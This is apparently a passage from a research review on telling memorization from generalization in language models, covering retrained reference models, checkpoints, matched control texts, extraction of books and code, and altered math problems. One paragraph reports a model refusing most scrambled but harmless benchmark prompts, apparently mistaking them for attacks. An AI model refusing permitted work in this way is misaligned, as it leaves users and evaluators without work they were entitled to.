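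The fixed threshold of 0.2 also gave misleading totals. At the point in training where models predicted unseen strings best, the reproduction measure classed no strings as memorized in a high-entropy language and nearly all as memorized in a low-entropy one. The two comparative measures classed nearly all strings as memorized in the high-entropy language and a smaller but sizeable share in the low-entropy one. So most of what the reproduction measure counted as memorization in the predictable, low-entropy language was the model's knowledge of the grammar.

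Real training data contains many strings like that. Ghosh and colleagues tested OLMo-1B on strings that Pythia-1B had supposedly memorized. One is a patent-style list of DNA sequences in which every entry repeats the same sentence, with the sequence number and the clone number each going up by one. Another repeats the words "PLEASE COME TO MEXICO CITY" over and over.

OLMo-1B stood in for versions of Pythia-1B retrained without each string, which would have cost too much to produce. On 38.52% of the 10,000 strings, OLMo-1B did at least as well as Pythia-1B.

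But a stand-in may itself have memorized a string. One of the strings is a line of web code containing a checksum, a long sequence of characters calculated from a file's contents so that browsers can detect tampering. The characters look random, and a model couldn't predict them just by being good at continuing text. OLMo-1B completed the line perfectly, so it must have seen the checksum in its own training data.

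### Two models trained on opposite halves

The 400-model study needed 1,200 training runs across its three collections, and its models had only about 112 million parameters. Nobody could do this for a frontier model. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, make do with two models. They split a dataset at random into halves, train one model on each half in the same way, and compare the log-probabilities that the two models give to each token of an item:

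advantage = log P(token | earlier text, model trained on the item's half) − log P(token | earlier text, model trained on the other half)

If the model that trained on the item gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the other model gives it 0.1, the advantage is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. General patterns appear in both halves, so they raise both models' probabilities and cancel out. The researchers developed the measure to protect private data. TRAP is a training method that penalizes a model for each token on which its advantage is too large.

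The advantage, averaged over many random splits and training runs, equals counterfactual memorization with log-probability as the measure of performance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that a single pair of models gives a noisy estimate, because the result depends on one split and one training run of each model. The method is therefore better for estimating how much a model has memorized across a set of items than for deciding whether it memorized a particular one.

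One experiment directly tests whether a model stores answers that it could work out. The researchers wrote fictional files on job applicants and trained models to give each applicant's "portal number". A hidden rule determined the number from six details in the file. The rule had five versions, ranging from a small lookup table to a complicated calculation. To test for memory, they withheld the file and gave the model only the applicant's name and application number.

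With the easiest rule, the models learned to derive the number within a few passes, and when they did best on unseen applicants, they had memorized almost none of the answers. With the harder rules, they never learned the rule and memorized the numbers instead. The models were small, with at most a billion parameters, but the result suggests that how much a model memorizes depends partly on whether it can solve the task. A strong model might therefore learn a general method from the same training problems that a weak model would memorize.

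A model can do well on average on unseen text and still have memorized a few items. In another experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples asked for an applicant's favourite number, which was random and appeared nowhere in the file. The researchers stopped training when average performance on unseen examples was best, and by then the model had memorized the 20 numbers almost perfectly. The other examples had kept the average improving for several more passes through the data, and each pass repeated the 20 numbers. A benchmark's questions are likewise a tiny part of a large training set.

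### Earlier versions of the same model

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. A checkpoint saved before the model trained on an item can serve as the reference model without extra training. It also comes from the model under test, whereas a pool of retrained models, as Lesci and colleagues note, shows how much models of that design memorize on average.

The drawback is that a model improves at everything between two checkpoints, including text it never trains on. Lesci and colleagues correct for this with a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

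memorization = (change on the trained passages) − (change on held-out passages)

Suppose the average log-probability of a batch of passages rises from −200 to −180 after the model trains on it. Over the same period, the average for held-out passages rises from −205 to −190. The batch gained 20 and the held-out passages gained 15, so the estimate of memorization is 5. The calculation assumes that without training on the batch, both averages would have risen by the same amount. If the batch were all Python code and the held-out passages all prose, a general improvement at programming would look like memorization.

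Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models, using about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones. Every model showed some memorization immediately after training on a batch. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, retained none of it, and larger models retained more. Much of what the models memorized early had faded by the end of the first pass through the data. A model can therefore have trained on a test item without remembering it when tested. The estimates are averages over groups of passages, so they cannot show whether a model memorized a particular item.

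### Code that behaves like the original

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, researchers at Meta used checkpoints to measure how often a model reproduces a program's behaviour in differently written code, as with the rate-limiting function described earlier. Their main model was OLMo-3 32B, whose developers published its training data and checkpoints. The reference model was a checkpoint from general pretraining, and the target model was a later checkpoint that had also trained on additional selected material.

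A language model went through the functions of 10 to 50 lines in that collection's code and picked out those with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules. This gave 5,000 functions for most of the datasets. Both OLMo checkpoints received each function's opening line, which gives its name and inputs, along with the code before it, up to 250 tokens in total. Each then wrote the rest of the function without its written description.

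An AI coding agent compared behaviour by running the original function and both models' versions on the same inputs. Many functions needed other software to run, so the agent built simulated versions of what was missing. It aimed for ten different inputs per function. A result counted only if at least eight inputs worked, they covered at least 80% of the original's lines, and they produced at least two different outcomes. Two runs matched only if everything observable was the same, including returned values, errors, printed text and changes to files. The agent reached a usable result for about 90% of the functions, compared with 12.8% for simpler automation.

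The researchers counted a function as functionally memorized under three conditions:

- The target model's version matched the original's behaviour on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Its wording differed enough from the original to score below 0.75 for similarity.
- The reference model's version matched the original's behaviour on less than 80% of the inputs.

Across four models and five programming languages, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. The range was 1.0% to 3.4% for OLMo-3 32B and 0.7% to 2.8% for its smaller 7B version. Two older code models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder, ranged from 0.3% to 0.5%, perhaps because they wrote fewer working functions overall.

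In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model's version was organized differently and scored only 0.26 for similarity of wording, but it contained the same values and matched the original's output on 80% of the inputs. The reference model's version matched on none. A search for similar wording would have missed 92.2% of the functions that the behaviour test flagged for OLMo-3 32B. Conversely, 66.9% of the functions that the wording test flagged did not behave like the original, often because the similarity was in boilerplate or comments.

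The reference model also changes the study's result for ordinary copying. The target model reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions almost word for word, and without a comparison, an evaluator would report that as the rate of memorization. But the reference model, which had not yet trained on the collection, reproduced 1.2%. Only the target model reproduced the 0.5% mentioned earlier, which is about 25 functions in a sample of 5,000, compared with 80 at the 1.6% rate. The 0.5% is slightly more than the difference between the two models' rates because the reference model reproduced a few functions that the target model did not.

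Running the code took two minutes per function for Python and five for Rust, so the researchers tried having a language model judge from the text whether two functions did the same thing. The best judge found 68% of the true matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the non-matches. Because only about 2% of the functions were true matches, among 5,000 functions it would correctly flag about 67 and wrongly flag about 49. The judge can therefore narrow the search but cannot replace running the code.

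### Exposure and skill

Between the two checkpoints, the target model trained on a great deal of material besides the tested functions, so it may have become better at programming. The researchers acknowledge that some of what they count as memorization could be improved skill. The 80% cut-off makes this more likely, because a function counts as memorized even if the target model matches on eight inputs out of ten and the reference model matches on seven.

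The study could also err in the other direction. Part of the code collection was already in the pretraining data, so the reference model may have memorized some of the functions. Those functions would fail the third condition, so the study would miss them. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the 0.3% to 3.4% range could be too high or too low.

An evaluator could apply the correction that Lesci and colleagues use by running the same test on similar functions that neither checkpoint had trained on. If the share that only the later checkpoint gets right is 3% for the trained functions and 1% for the untrained ones, about 2 points are due to exposure.

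How strongly a correct answer on a single function suggests memory depends on how much of the function's behaviour a programmer could guess. If the function returns fixed values for certain cities, better programming skill would not give the target model those values, so memory is by far the likelier explanation. But the name `is_leap_year` and the calendar determine what that function must do, so if a later checkpoint gets it right and an earlier one doesn't, the later one may just have learned to program the rule.

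## How can recall be tested when the model cannot be retrained?

Retraining a frontier model costs far too much for an outside evaluator, and developers rarely publish the training data or checkpoints of their strongest models. Counterfactual memorization compares several models on the same text, but an evaluator who has only the finished model can compare its scores on different texts. Cooper and colleagues call this a matched comparison. They score the model on texts that they know or suspect were in its training data, then use the same prompts and scoring on controls, which are similar texts written after the training cutoff. The model cannot have memorized the controls, so their scores measure how well it predicts text of that kind without memorization.

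Two sports quotations show why the controls matter. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text can elicit it. Using a slightly relaxed version of their method, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." But they also found a 22-token prompt that elicited a 23-token remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The search had put some of Brunson's own words into the prompt. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't prove it, because it also succeeds on text the model never saw.

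### Ranking a text against its controls

To decide how high a score must be, Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a statistical test that relies only on ranks. The score is usually the probability that the model gives the target after its prefix. If there are N controls, the p-value of the text under test is:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the text) / (N + 1)

The evaluator chooses in advance how often to tolerate a false claim of memorization, and makes the claim only if p is no higher than that limit. With 99 controls, the denominator is 100:

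| Controls scoring at least as high | p-value | Claim at a 5% limit? | Claim at a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.05 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 40 | 0.41 | no | no |

The same rule gives a threshold. For a limit α, the evaluator multiplies α by N + 1 and rounds down to a whole number K. The text must score strictly higher than the K-th highest control. With 99 controls and a 5% limit, K is 5, so the text must score higher than the fifth-highest control.

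The test assumes exchangeability. If the text is a non-member and the evaluator picked it in the same way as the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Such a text will land in the top five 5% of the time, so the evaluator will wrongly claim memorization at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of scores.

With 99 controls, an evaluator cannot set the limit on the rate of false claims below 1%, and a limit of 0.1% takes at least 999 controls. The limit applies to each text separately, so someone who tests 1,000 non-members at 5% should expect about 50 false claims. It also holds only on average over all the sets of controls the evaluator might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a limit of 0.1%, the actual rate is between about 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of such sets.

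Exchangeability is hard to guarantee. The controls must share the tested text's source, format, length and anything else that affects the score. If they are harder to predict than the tested text, the threshold will be too low and the evaluator will make too many false claims. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish the false-positive rate of membership tests. That would require knowing how the model would behave if it had not trained on the text, and outsiders don't know what was in the training data and can't retrain a large model. The paper does accept data extraction as sound evidence.

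Cooper and colleagues test a narrower hypothesis, that the text comes from the same source as the controls and, like them, was not in the training data. They concede that matching is always a best effort. The objection is still partly valid, because a model trained up to 2023 has probably been trained on news about the subject of a 2022 Wikipedia entry, but on nothing about an event in 2024. It may predict the 2022 entry better than an entry on the 2024 event even if it trained on neither entry, and a matched comparison would count the difference as memorization.

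### Short and long targets on Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment on OLMo 2 32B compared 5,000 member passages with 5,000 controls. The members came from entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and the controls from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued it with greedy decoding, and only an exact match counted.

| Target length | Members reproduced | Control floor |
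|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor comes from the p-value formula. The model reproduced 91 of the ten-token controls, which gives a floor of (91 + 1) / 5,001, or 1.84%. It reproduced only one of the 50-token controls, which gives a floor of 0.04%, but that is too high because the control turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

The model reproduced ten times as many short targets as long ones, but the long matches are better evidence of memory. Suppose a model gives each token of an unfamiliar passage a probability of 0.7 and each token of a memorized passage 0.95. Its chance of reproducing a ten-token target is then about 3% for the unfamiliar passage and 60% for the memorized one, a ratio of about 21. For a 50-token target, the chances are about 0.000002% and 8%, a ratio of about 4 million. Each extra token increases the ratio,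 provided the model could not easily predict that token without having memorized the passage.

Cooper and colleagues also scored targets by their probability, which let them hold the false-positive rate at about 0.1% for both lengths. The threshold was 0.95 for ten-token targets, because the model gave some of the controls probabilities near 1, and 0.0000089 for 50-token targets. They then subtracted the false-positive rate from the share of members above the threshold. The result, which they call the calibrated memorization rate, was 1.06% for the short targets and 2.64% for the long ones.

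A few bad controls can change such results greatly. A thorough check found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text. At the strictest limit, where a member must beat every control, removing those 12 raised the calibrated rate for 50-token targets from 0.44% to 3.06%. Contamination of this kind makes the test stricter, while controls that are too hard to predict make it more lenient.

The comparison also helps separate memory from skill in models of different sizes. Larger models predict all text better, so they would reproduce more training text even if they memorized no more of it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the calibrated rate was 7.62% for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, 9.08% for the 13-billion version and 11.38% for the 32-billion version. The larger models therefore seemed to memorize more, even after allowing for their better predictions.

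Short matches have become an issue in copyright lawsuits. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticizes a study that reported extensive memorization of books. The study counted matching runs of as few as five words, included no controls, and used detailed plot summaries as prompts, which may have supplied some of the matching words. Cooper wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the study in court.

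### Books, and passages too improbable to extract

Sometimes an evaluator wants to test recall of one particular document rather than a large collection. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the book's first few words were enough to elicit nearly all of it.

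For the later comparison, the researchers paired four books from Llama's training data with books that the same authors published after the cutoff. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens and calculated the probability of the second 50 tokens given the first 50. They set the threshold for each pair at the highest probability in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

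They first removed quotations of older text from the newer books. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025), for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven". A single famous quotation can push the threshold so close to 1 that almost nothing in the older book would pass.

| Older book | Threshold | Share of book above it | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|
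| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

Nobody knows the false-positive rate of these thresholds, because each one is the highest score in a single book. Another new Dan Brown novel might have contained a more predictable passage than the one that set the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*. But most of the passages that passed beat their thresholds by a very wide margin. Books also don't pass just because they are older, since *Killer Instinct* was in the training data and scored no higher than its control.

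A passage can pass the threshold even though the model will never produce it in practice. If a passage has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10⁻²¹, reaching a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if it passes the threshold and the model would also produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets both conditions word for word, while 68.5% meets the first. A benchmark usually allows only a few attempts, so a memory this faint won't produce a copied answer. It could still help by making the right idea a little more likely at a difficult step, which a search for verbatim copies wouldn't reveal.

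### Can a model complete text it never saw?

A model can complete a passage word for word even when its training data contained no exact copy of that passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. Given the first 25 tokens of a training document, their main model, which had 1.6 billion parameters, produced the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases. The researchers deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

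They then used a much stricter filter, deleting any stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. This removed about 31% of the training data. The retrained model still completed about 1% of the sequences, and more of these completions were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on many scrambled versions of recent texts of about 1,000 characters, but never on an intact copy. Each version had different tokens replaced by random ones. The models still learned to complete the texts, and one with only 0.5 billion parameters completed a text word for word even though half the tokens had been replaced in training. A dishonest developer could therefore train on a disguised benchmark and truthfully report that no long phrase from it was in the training data.

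Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *How much do language models memorize?*, that even a long answer need not come from memory. For example, 2¹⁰⁰ has 31 digits, but arithmetic determines all of them.

The researchers also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. With very small training sets, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the share of training sequences they could complete fell until it was almost the same as the share for 10,000 unseen sequences. The researchers conclude that with enough deduplicated data, generalization accounts for all successful completions. Their estimate of how much a model can store supports this conclusion. At about 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while developers have trained a model of that size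 on roughly 7 terabytes of text.

Cooper and colleagues reply that neither team removed near copies of training text from the sequences it treated as unseen. A model that completes such a sequence may be remembering the near copy. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) supports treating near copies as members of the training data. It reports an experiment that planted sequences in a model's training data and measured how well a test could detect that the model had trained on them. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten identical copies gave a score of 0.90, and ten copies with four tokens replaced in each gave 0.87. With about a third of the tokens replaced, the score was 0.68, still higher than the 0.59 for a single copy.

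The reply is convincing about the 40%. Liu and colleagues themselves searched for near copies of a random sample of the surviving sequences, and found some for every sequence. Many came from websites that repeat the same paragraph across many pages, changing only a surname or a date. The reply explains less of the remaining 1%, since a model can continue Roman numerals without any near copy. But a matched comparison would handle the numerals correctly, because the model would also continue them in the controls.

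It is also less damaging to the result from Morris and colleagues, whose experiment is a kind of matched comparison, with unseen sequences from the same source as controls. Near copies among those controls would hide some memorization, as the 12 contaminated Wikipedia passages did, but the result may well be right for text that occurs only once. Passages from a famous novel probably occur on many web pages, so a model could memorize them while memorizing almost nothing of an average page.

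The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that a verbatim match proves little when the text is easy to predict, and Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model completed a complex passage without similar text in its training data. But their work does undermine the practice of declaring a benchmark clean because no long phrase from it appears in the training data.

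### Choosing controls for code, mathematics and proofs

Controls for structured material must also match the tested items in difficulty and in how strongly the context determines the target. Suppose an evaluator compares old Lean theorems with ones added after the model's training cutoff, and counts how often the model writes the published proof. Suppose also that the model does this for 50% of simple arithmetic theorems and 5% of all others, whether or not it has seen them. If 60% of the old theorems are simple arithmetic but only 10% of the new ones are, the model will reproduce 32% of the old proofs and 9.5% of the new ones. The difference in the mix of theorems accounts for this entire gap, which the evaluator could mistake for evidence of memorization.

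The evaluator can avoid this error by using an automated prover to sort the theorems into those that a single command proves and those that need more, then comparing old and new theorems within each group. In the first group, the model will probably give many controls a probability close to 1, so hardly any old theorem could pass the threshold. That is the right result, because a one-word proof such as `omega` is not evidence of memory.

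Longer targets solve this problem in prose but not in code. If the context determines nearly every token, a competent model predicts 50 tokens of an unseen program almost as well as 50 tokens of a familiar one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the search for completed sequences on OLMo-2-1B and reports that many of the sequences were software licences and other boilerplate. Code evaluations reveal more about recall when the targets involve free choices, such as comments, variable names or the order of independent steps.

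New code is also a risky source of controls. Programmers copy old files into new projects, so a repository created after the cutoff may contain a lot of code the model has seen, which would set the threshold too high. A new project may also call functions that didn't exist before the cutoff. Even a very skilled model cannot guess their names, which would set the threshold too low.

Some items have no close controls. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes stories, since Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another. Similarly, nobody can set a new problem for a 1985 mathematics competition. An evaluator can use recent competition problems instead, but must say how they differ from the old ones in style and difficulty.

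If an item passes the threshold and the controls are good, the evaluator has evidence that the model memorized it or a near copy. The model might still have been able to solve it without relying on memory. The model may also have memorized an item that fails. A different prompt might have elicited it, or the target may be so predictable that memory makes no visible difference. Failing doesn't show competence either, because a model that writes nonsense for every theorem will never pass the threshold.

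## What does a lower score on altered mathematics problems show?

An old competition problem has no close controls, but an evaluator can alter the problem. If a model solves the original and fails the variant, it may have remembered the original. Researchers alter software tasks and formal theorems in the same way. A lower score on the variants is hard to interpret because the effect of remembering a solution depends on how the problem was altered, and scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to memory.

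### What a remembered solution would do

The 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a school contest, included this problem. Cities A and B are 45 miles apart. Alicia cycles from A towards B at 18 miles per hour. Beth leaves B at the same time and cycles towards A at 12 miles per hour. How far from A do they meet? They approach each other at 30 miles per hour, so they meet after an hour and a half, when Alicia has covered 27 miles.

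An evaluator can change the wording, the numbers or conditions, or the rules of arithmetic:

| Alteration | Right answer | Is the remembered answer, 27, still right? | Does the remembered method still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alicia and Beth become Omar and Lin | 27 | yes | yes |
| The speeds become 10 and 20 | 15 | no | yes |
| Beth leaves 50 minutes later | 33 | no | only if adapted |
| The answer must be in base seven | 36 | no | yes, with an extra step |

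In the third row, Alicia covers 15 miles before Beth leaves. They close the remaining 30 miles in an hour, and Alicia covers another 18 in that time. In the last row, 27 is three sevens and six ones, so it is written as 36 in base seven.

A model that had stored only the number 27 would pass the first test, if it still recognized the problem, and fail the other three. A model that had stored the method would also pass the second.

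### Changes that keep the answer

If an altered problem has the same answer as the original, a steady score is little evidence for or against recall, because a remembered answer is still right. A lower score shows that the model depends on the wording. The new text may lack a cue that triggered the model's memory, or it may just be harder for the model to read.

In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) altered all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam Competition, a difficult contest for North American undergraduates. They renamed the variables in four ways. In a problem about a buoy, for example, r became "radius", the unrelated noun "monument", the misleading "perimeterlength" or the random string "qzxwvtnp".

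The new names had little effect on the 18 models tested. Random strings lowered the score of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 78.4% to 72.9%. Descriptive names made almost no difference on average, and a few models did slightly better with them, including OpenAI's o3, which rose from 51.5% to 52.8%.

A follow-up experiment tested why a model might solve an original problem but fail the renamed version. The researchers gave four models the failed problems again, either with no hint or with the opening of a solution. The opening of an expert's solution helped. The opening of the model's own earlier, correct solution, with the variables renamed to match, did not help significantly more than no hint. If the new names had merely hidden a remembered solution, its opening should have helped the model recall it. The researchers cut each solution off at the first equation, which may have been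 too early, but the result counts against recall as the main explanation.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text much more severely. It used problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder school contest. Its 13 alterations included reversing the letters of every word, mixing the letters of two problems and writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. Each alteration was fully reversible, and the prompt explained how to decode the text where necessary. On average, scores fell 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 47% and 53% for two smaller open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B.

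None of these figures measures how much the models had memorized. A model that decodes the text recovers the original problem and can use a remembered answer. GPT-5.4 could have memorized every answer and still lost only 3%. The open models often failed to decode the text. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-30B scored 16% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and about 1% when it ran up and down the columns. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training makes it treat such text as an attack.

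An evaluator can also add or remove sentences. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant statements such as "He runs 60 meters each sprint" into problems. On AIME 2025, one such sentence lowered o3's score from 88.7% to 87.3%. Adding twice as many irrelevant sentences as each problem originally had lowered the score to 80.7%. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the same change lowered the score of Gemma-2-2b, a small model, from 63.5% to 12.0%.

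Sun and colleagues then deleted the question from GSM8K problems, and the models still gave the expected answer to between 20% and 40% of them. The researchers see this as a sign of memory. In their example, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. Many readers would guess that the missing question asks how much profit he made. Also deleting the questions from matched, newly written word problems would separate guessing the question from recalling the problem.

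### Changes that alter the answer

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, turned GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, because a remembered answer is wrong once the numbers change. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) reports that models' scores on GSM-Symbolic differed from their scores on the original problems by up to 15%, which the benchmark's creators took as a sign of pattern matching rather than reasoning.

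The effect is much smaller in a newer model. Kutakh tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. It solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions. In 18 pairs it solved only the original, and in 5 it solved only the altered version.

Scores drop more on harder problems. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) contains 522 Putnam problems and programs that generate variants of 100 of them. The variants have reworded text and new variable names, and 37 of the 100 problems also get new constants. All 19 models did worse on the variants. The researchers give the drop for o1-preview, the strongest model, as 19.6 points in one place and 17% in another.

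They also contaminated a model deliberately, by training it on the problems, and compared its scores before and after:

| | Originals | Variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 12% | 11 points |
| After training | 80% | 33% | 47 points |

This is good evidence that memorizing the originals causes a large drop, but not that every drop comes from memorization. The model already scored 11 points lower on the variants before this training, either because it had seen some originals earlier or because the variants were harder. The rise from 12% to 33% on the variants is not clear evidence of learning, because most of the variants kept their original answers and remembering those answers could have raised the score.

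The problem about Alicia and Beth comes from *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025), a study of problems from three contests. The researchers replaced the constants with variables and worked out by hand how each answer depends on them. Alicia's speed can vary between 10 and 20 miles per hour, and Beth's is always 30 minus Alicia's. They tested models on up to five versions of each problem. The loose score is the average over the versions, while the strict score gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every version.

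| Model | Contest | Original | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AMC 2023 | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| Light-R1-7B | AMC 2023 | 78.6% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 81.5% | 75.2% | 61.3% |
| o4-mini | AIME 2025 | 93.4% | 87.0% | 76.7% |

Hao and colleagues made a deeper change by summarizing the steps of each Putnam solution and having a language model write a new problem that the same steps would solve. In the buoy problem, for example, two cones became one, which changed the best ratio of height to radius. These rewrites lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 78.4% to 63.5%, and the median drop across the 18 models was 10.3 points.

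A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did no better. On 76 problems where it gave usable answers to both versions, it solved 56.6% of the originals and 32.9% of the rewrites. In three runs, a related model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 26, 22 and 20 points lower on the rewrites, so one unlucky run cannot explain the gap. Even the newest models in these mathematics studies are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

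### Changes to the rules

A 2023 study called *Reasoning or Reciting?* altered problems more radically, with tasks such as addition in base nine. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) automated such changes, taking simple calculations from GSM8K and changing the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. Depending on the rule, 123 + 10 equals 1,230 (the plus sign means multiplication), 138 (every result increases by 5) or 205 (the result is written in base eight).

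GPT-5 scored 19.8% when it had neither the rule nor any examples. It could only do ordinary arithmetic, and the ordinary answer is right by coincidence in about a fifth of the questions. For example, rotating the digits of 52 by two places gives 52 again. GPT-5 scored 83.7% with the rule alone, 87.2% with 512 worked examples alone, and 96.4% with both.

With this design, the evaluator can see the score and also count how many wrong answers would be correct under the ordinary rules. O'Brien and colleagues call these answers reversions and treat them as a sign of memorized knowledge. But a reversion shows only that the model did not apply the new rule. A pocket calculator, which has no memorized sums, would also answer 133 to 123 + 10.

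### Harder, ambiguous and wrongly marked variants

An altered problem may be harder than the original. Competition problems often have numbers that make the calculation neat, and changing them can make it messier.

Hao and colleagues tested this explanation on their rewrites. They showed a language model each original problem and its rewrite, with solutions, and asked whether one was harder, without revealing which was the original. The model judged the two equally hard in 537 pairs, the rewrite harder in 487 and the rewrite easier in 27. On the pairs judged equally hard, the 18 models scored 3.4 points lower on the rewrites than on the originals. Across all pairs, they scored about 10 points lower.

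The models solved 21.5% of the originals in the equally hard pairs, compared with 28% of all originals, so their accuracy had less room to fall on these pairs. But the drop was also smaller as a share of original accuracy, at 16% compared with 35% overall. Difficulty therefore seems to explain a large part of the overall drop. It may also explain some of the 3.4-point drop on the equally hard pairs, since Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's judgement is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

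Recall might explain little of the rest. Most of the older Putnam problems come from printed books, and Hao and colleagues think accurate digital copies were rarely in training data. If they are right, the models cannot have memorized the wording of most originals. Gulati and colleagues instead assume that models trained on the internet have probably seen the competition's problems. Neither team could inspect the commercial models' training data.

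Variants can also be ambiguous. The hint for the base-eight questions in *MATHEMAGIC* is that "the numeral system was changed to base 8". The expected answer to 123 + 10 is 205, because the researchers convert only the result. But a solver could reasonably read all the numbers as base eight, which gives 133. The benchmark would mark this answer wrong and count it as a reversion to ordinary arithmetic, where the answer is also 133. The general instructions add to the confusion by asking for "decimal numbers only". Changing the base was among the hardest rules for Qwen 72B, and the unclear wording may be part of the reason.

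If the original problem is ambiguous, a lower score on altered versions can look like a sign of recall when it isn't, though sometimes recall is the cause. In one of Kutakh's problems, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". He ends up with 200 items if "the number of cannolis" means those he just bought, and 240 if it means all he now has. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the original correctly almost every time. With new names and numbers, it failed 2 of 11 versions when it reasoned in words and 9 of 11 when it wrote code. On the original, it may have remembered which reading the answer assumes or settled on that reading by chance.

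Answer keys also contain mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and found that the official answer to 16 of them was wrong or physically impossible. It also discarded three questions set in invented universes because the rules were too vague to determine a single answer. An evaluator who changes the rules of arithmetic runs the same risk.

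### Inconsistent answers

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail the same problem on the next. The strict score in *VAR-MATH* is very sensitive to this because it requires a model to solve every version of a problem. A model that solves each version 90% of the time, independently, will solve all five only 59% of the time, so its score would drop even if it had memorized nothing. The loose score avoids this problem because it compares one average with another. On the altered AIME 2025 problems, o4-mini scored 16.7 points lower than on the originals by the strict measure, but only 6.4 points lower by the loose one. The other 10 points come from the requirement to be right every time.

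*Humanity's First Exam* shows that the strongest current models are still somewhat inconsistent. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with one original and three variations. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variations. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

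Ordinary errors are enough to explain a gap of this size. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right 89% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and a model can miscount the mugs in a picture without having memorized another picture.

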